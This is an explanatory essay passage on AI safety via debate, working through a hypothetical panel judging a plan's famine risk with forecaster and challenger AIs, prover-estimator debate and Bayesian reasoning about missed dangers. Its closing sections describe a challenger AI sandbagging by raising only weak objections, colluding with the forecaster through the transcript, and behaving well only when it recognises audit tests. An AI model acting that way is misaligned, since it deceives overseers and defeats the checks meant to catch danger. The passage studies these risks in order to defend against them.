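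Experiments suggest that debate can help human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but didn't improve significantly when a single expert argued for one answer. Combining several human judges' judgments by weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Weaker AI judges mostly showed no comparable gain and sometimes became less accurate, so a small, trusted AI may not be able to replace a human panel.

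*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which debate helped judges who couldn't see a text that the debaters could quote. The gains were smaller in mathematics, coding and logic. A preview is like the hidden text in that the challenger can point to futures that the reviewers don't have time to find.

Skilful presentation can also mislead judges. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tested rhetorical tricks designed to exploit judges' biases. The researchers used only debates in which a trick had already swayed an AI judge, so the study can't show how often such tricks would succeed. A challenger describing a famine could easily make it seem more probable than it is. These experiments also scored debates by whether people chose the right answer, and nobody knows the correct probability of a famine 40 years from now.

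### Settling a dispute over 0.1%

Suppose the challenger puts the risk of famine at 0.1% and the forecaster at 0.01%. If they disagree only about what the committed simulator predicts, a computer can draw 10,000 futures and count those with a famine. The expected count is about ten if the challenger is right and about one if the forecaster is. A rule that favors the challenger when the count is four or more, and the forecaster otherwise, would be wrong less than 2% of the time in either case.

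*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a way to break a dispute into parts. One system, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then disputes one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and they debate that subclaim in the same way. Here the forecaster could act as the prover and the challenger as the estimator.

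| Step towards famine | Challenger | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| A severe drought | 10% | 10% |
| A crop disease spreads, given the drought | 10% | 1% |
| Relief fails, given both | 10% | 10% |
| All three | 0.1% | 0.01% |

They now disagree only about how often the disease would spread after a drought. A computer could restart the simulator 100 times from just after a drought and count the outbreaks. The same cut-off of four would again be wrong less than 2% of the time, with 100 short simulations instead of 10,000 complete futures. This narrower question is also easier to check, since there are records of past droughts and crop diseases.

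Theory also suggests that a checker gains a lot from controlling the conditions of a draw. *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles* (Biswas, Bun and colleagues, 2025) studies a checker that can restrict a draw to two outcomes of its choice and see which comes up more often. With a prover's help, this checker can verify label-invariant properties with far fewer than √*N* draws, and can check the approximate probability of a single outcome. But comparing outcomes can't expose a prover that understates every probability by the same factor, so the checker also needs at least one probability established separately. The panel could use the frequency of ordinary droughts for this.

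In earlier debate designs, a dishonest debater could split an easy question into subclaims so difficult that its opponent couldn't find the flaw. Prover-estimator debate addresses this weakness, but an honest prover can win only if its argument is stable, which roughly means that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities don't change the conclusion. An argument about a 0.1% risk may well be unstable, because an error of a tenth of a percentage point would be as large as the risk itself.

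Even without stability, an honest estimator can defeat a false argument, so the forecaster should be the prover and have to prove that famine is improbable. If that argument fails, the plan stays unapproved. If the challenger had to prove that famine was probable instead, a correct but unstable warning might fail and the plan would go ahead.

The panel doesn't need to settle the dispute if it would reject the plan at both figures. If the famine would kill a billion people, the expected death toll is a million at the challenger's figure and 100,000 at the forecaster's. If the panel can't decide whom to believe and gives the figures equal weight, it should use their average, 0.055%, which is more than half the challenger's estimate.

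### When both systems miss the same danger

A challenger's failure to find a serious danger is evidence of safety only if the challenger had the knowledge and motive to find one. Suppose reviewers initially think a plan is equally likely to be safe or seriously dangerous, and an honest, well-informed challenger would find 90% of serious dangers. If the challenger finds none, the reviewers can be 91% confident that the plan is safe. If they also allow a 20% chance that the challenger shares the forecaster's blind spot or wants the plan approved, they can be only 78% confident.

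Adding more challengers of the same kind could not raise that above 83%, because they would all miss or hide the same danger. Two challengers whose failures were independent would raise it to 93%, so the panel should look for challengers with different information, such as another company's model or a group of plant disease specialists.

A shared interest between the challenger and the forecaster is harder to deal with. If both would gain power under the plan, the challenger might lose on purpose by raising only weak objections. Rewarding it for each danger it finds won't help if it values the plan's approval more than the reward. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) examines a related problem, in which debaters answer the question honestly but pursue other aims through what they disclose in the transcript. Two colluding systems might use the transcript to coordinate, so the challenger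 should submit its list of dangers before it sees anything the forecaster has written.

Auditors can test a challenger by hiding 20 known dangers in other plans. If it found all 20, the auditors could say with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 13.9% of dangers like those. That limit wouldn't cover dangers the auditors hadn't thought of, and a colluding challenger might recognise the tests and behave well only during them. The auditors should also include plans that people carried out long ago without disaster. A challenger that gave most of those plans a 10% chance of famine would be exaggerating, and the panel could discount its warnings.
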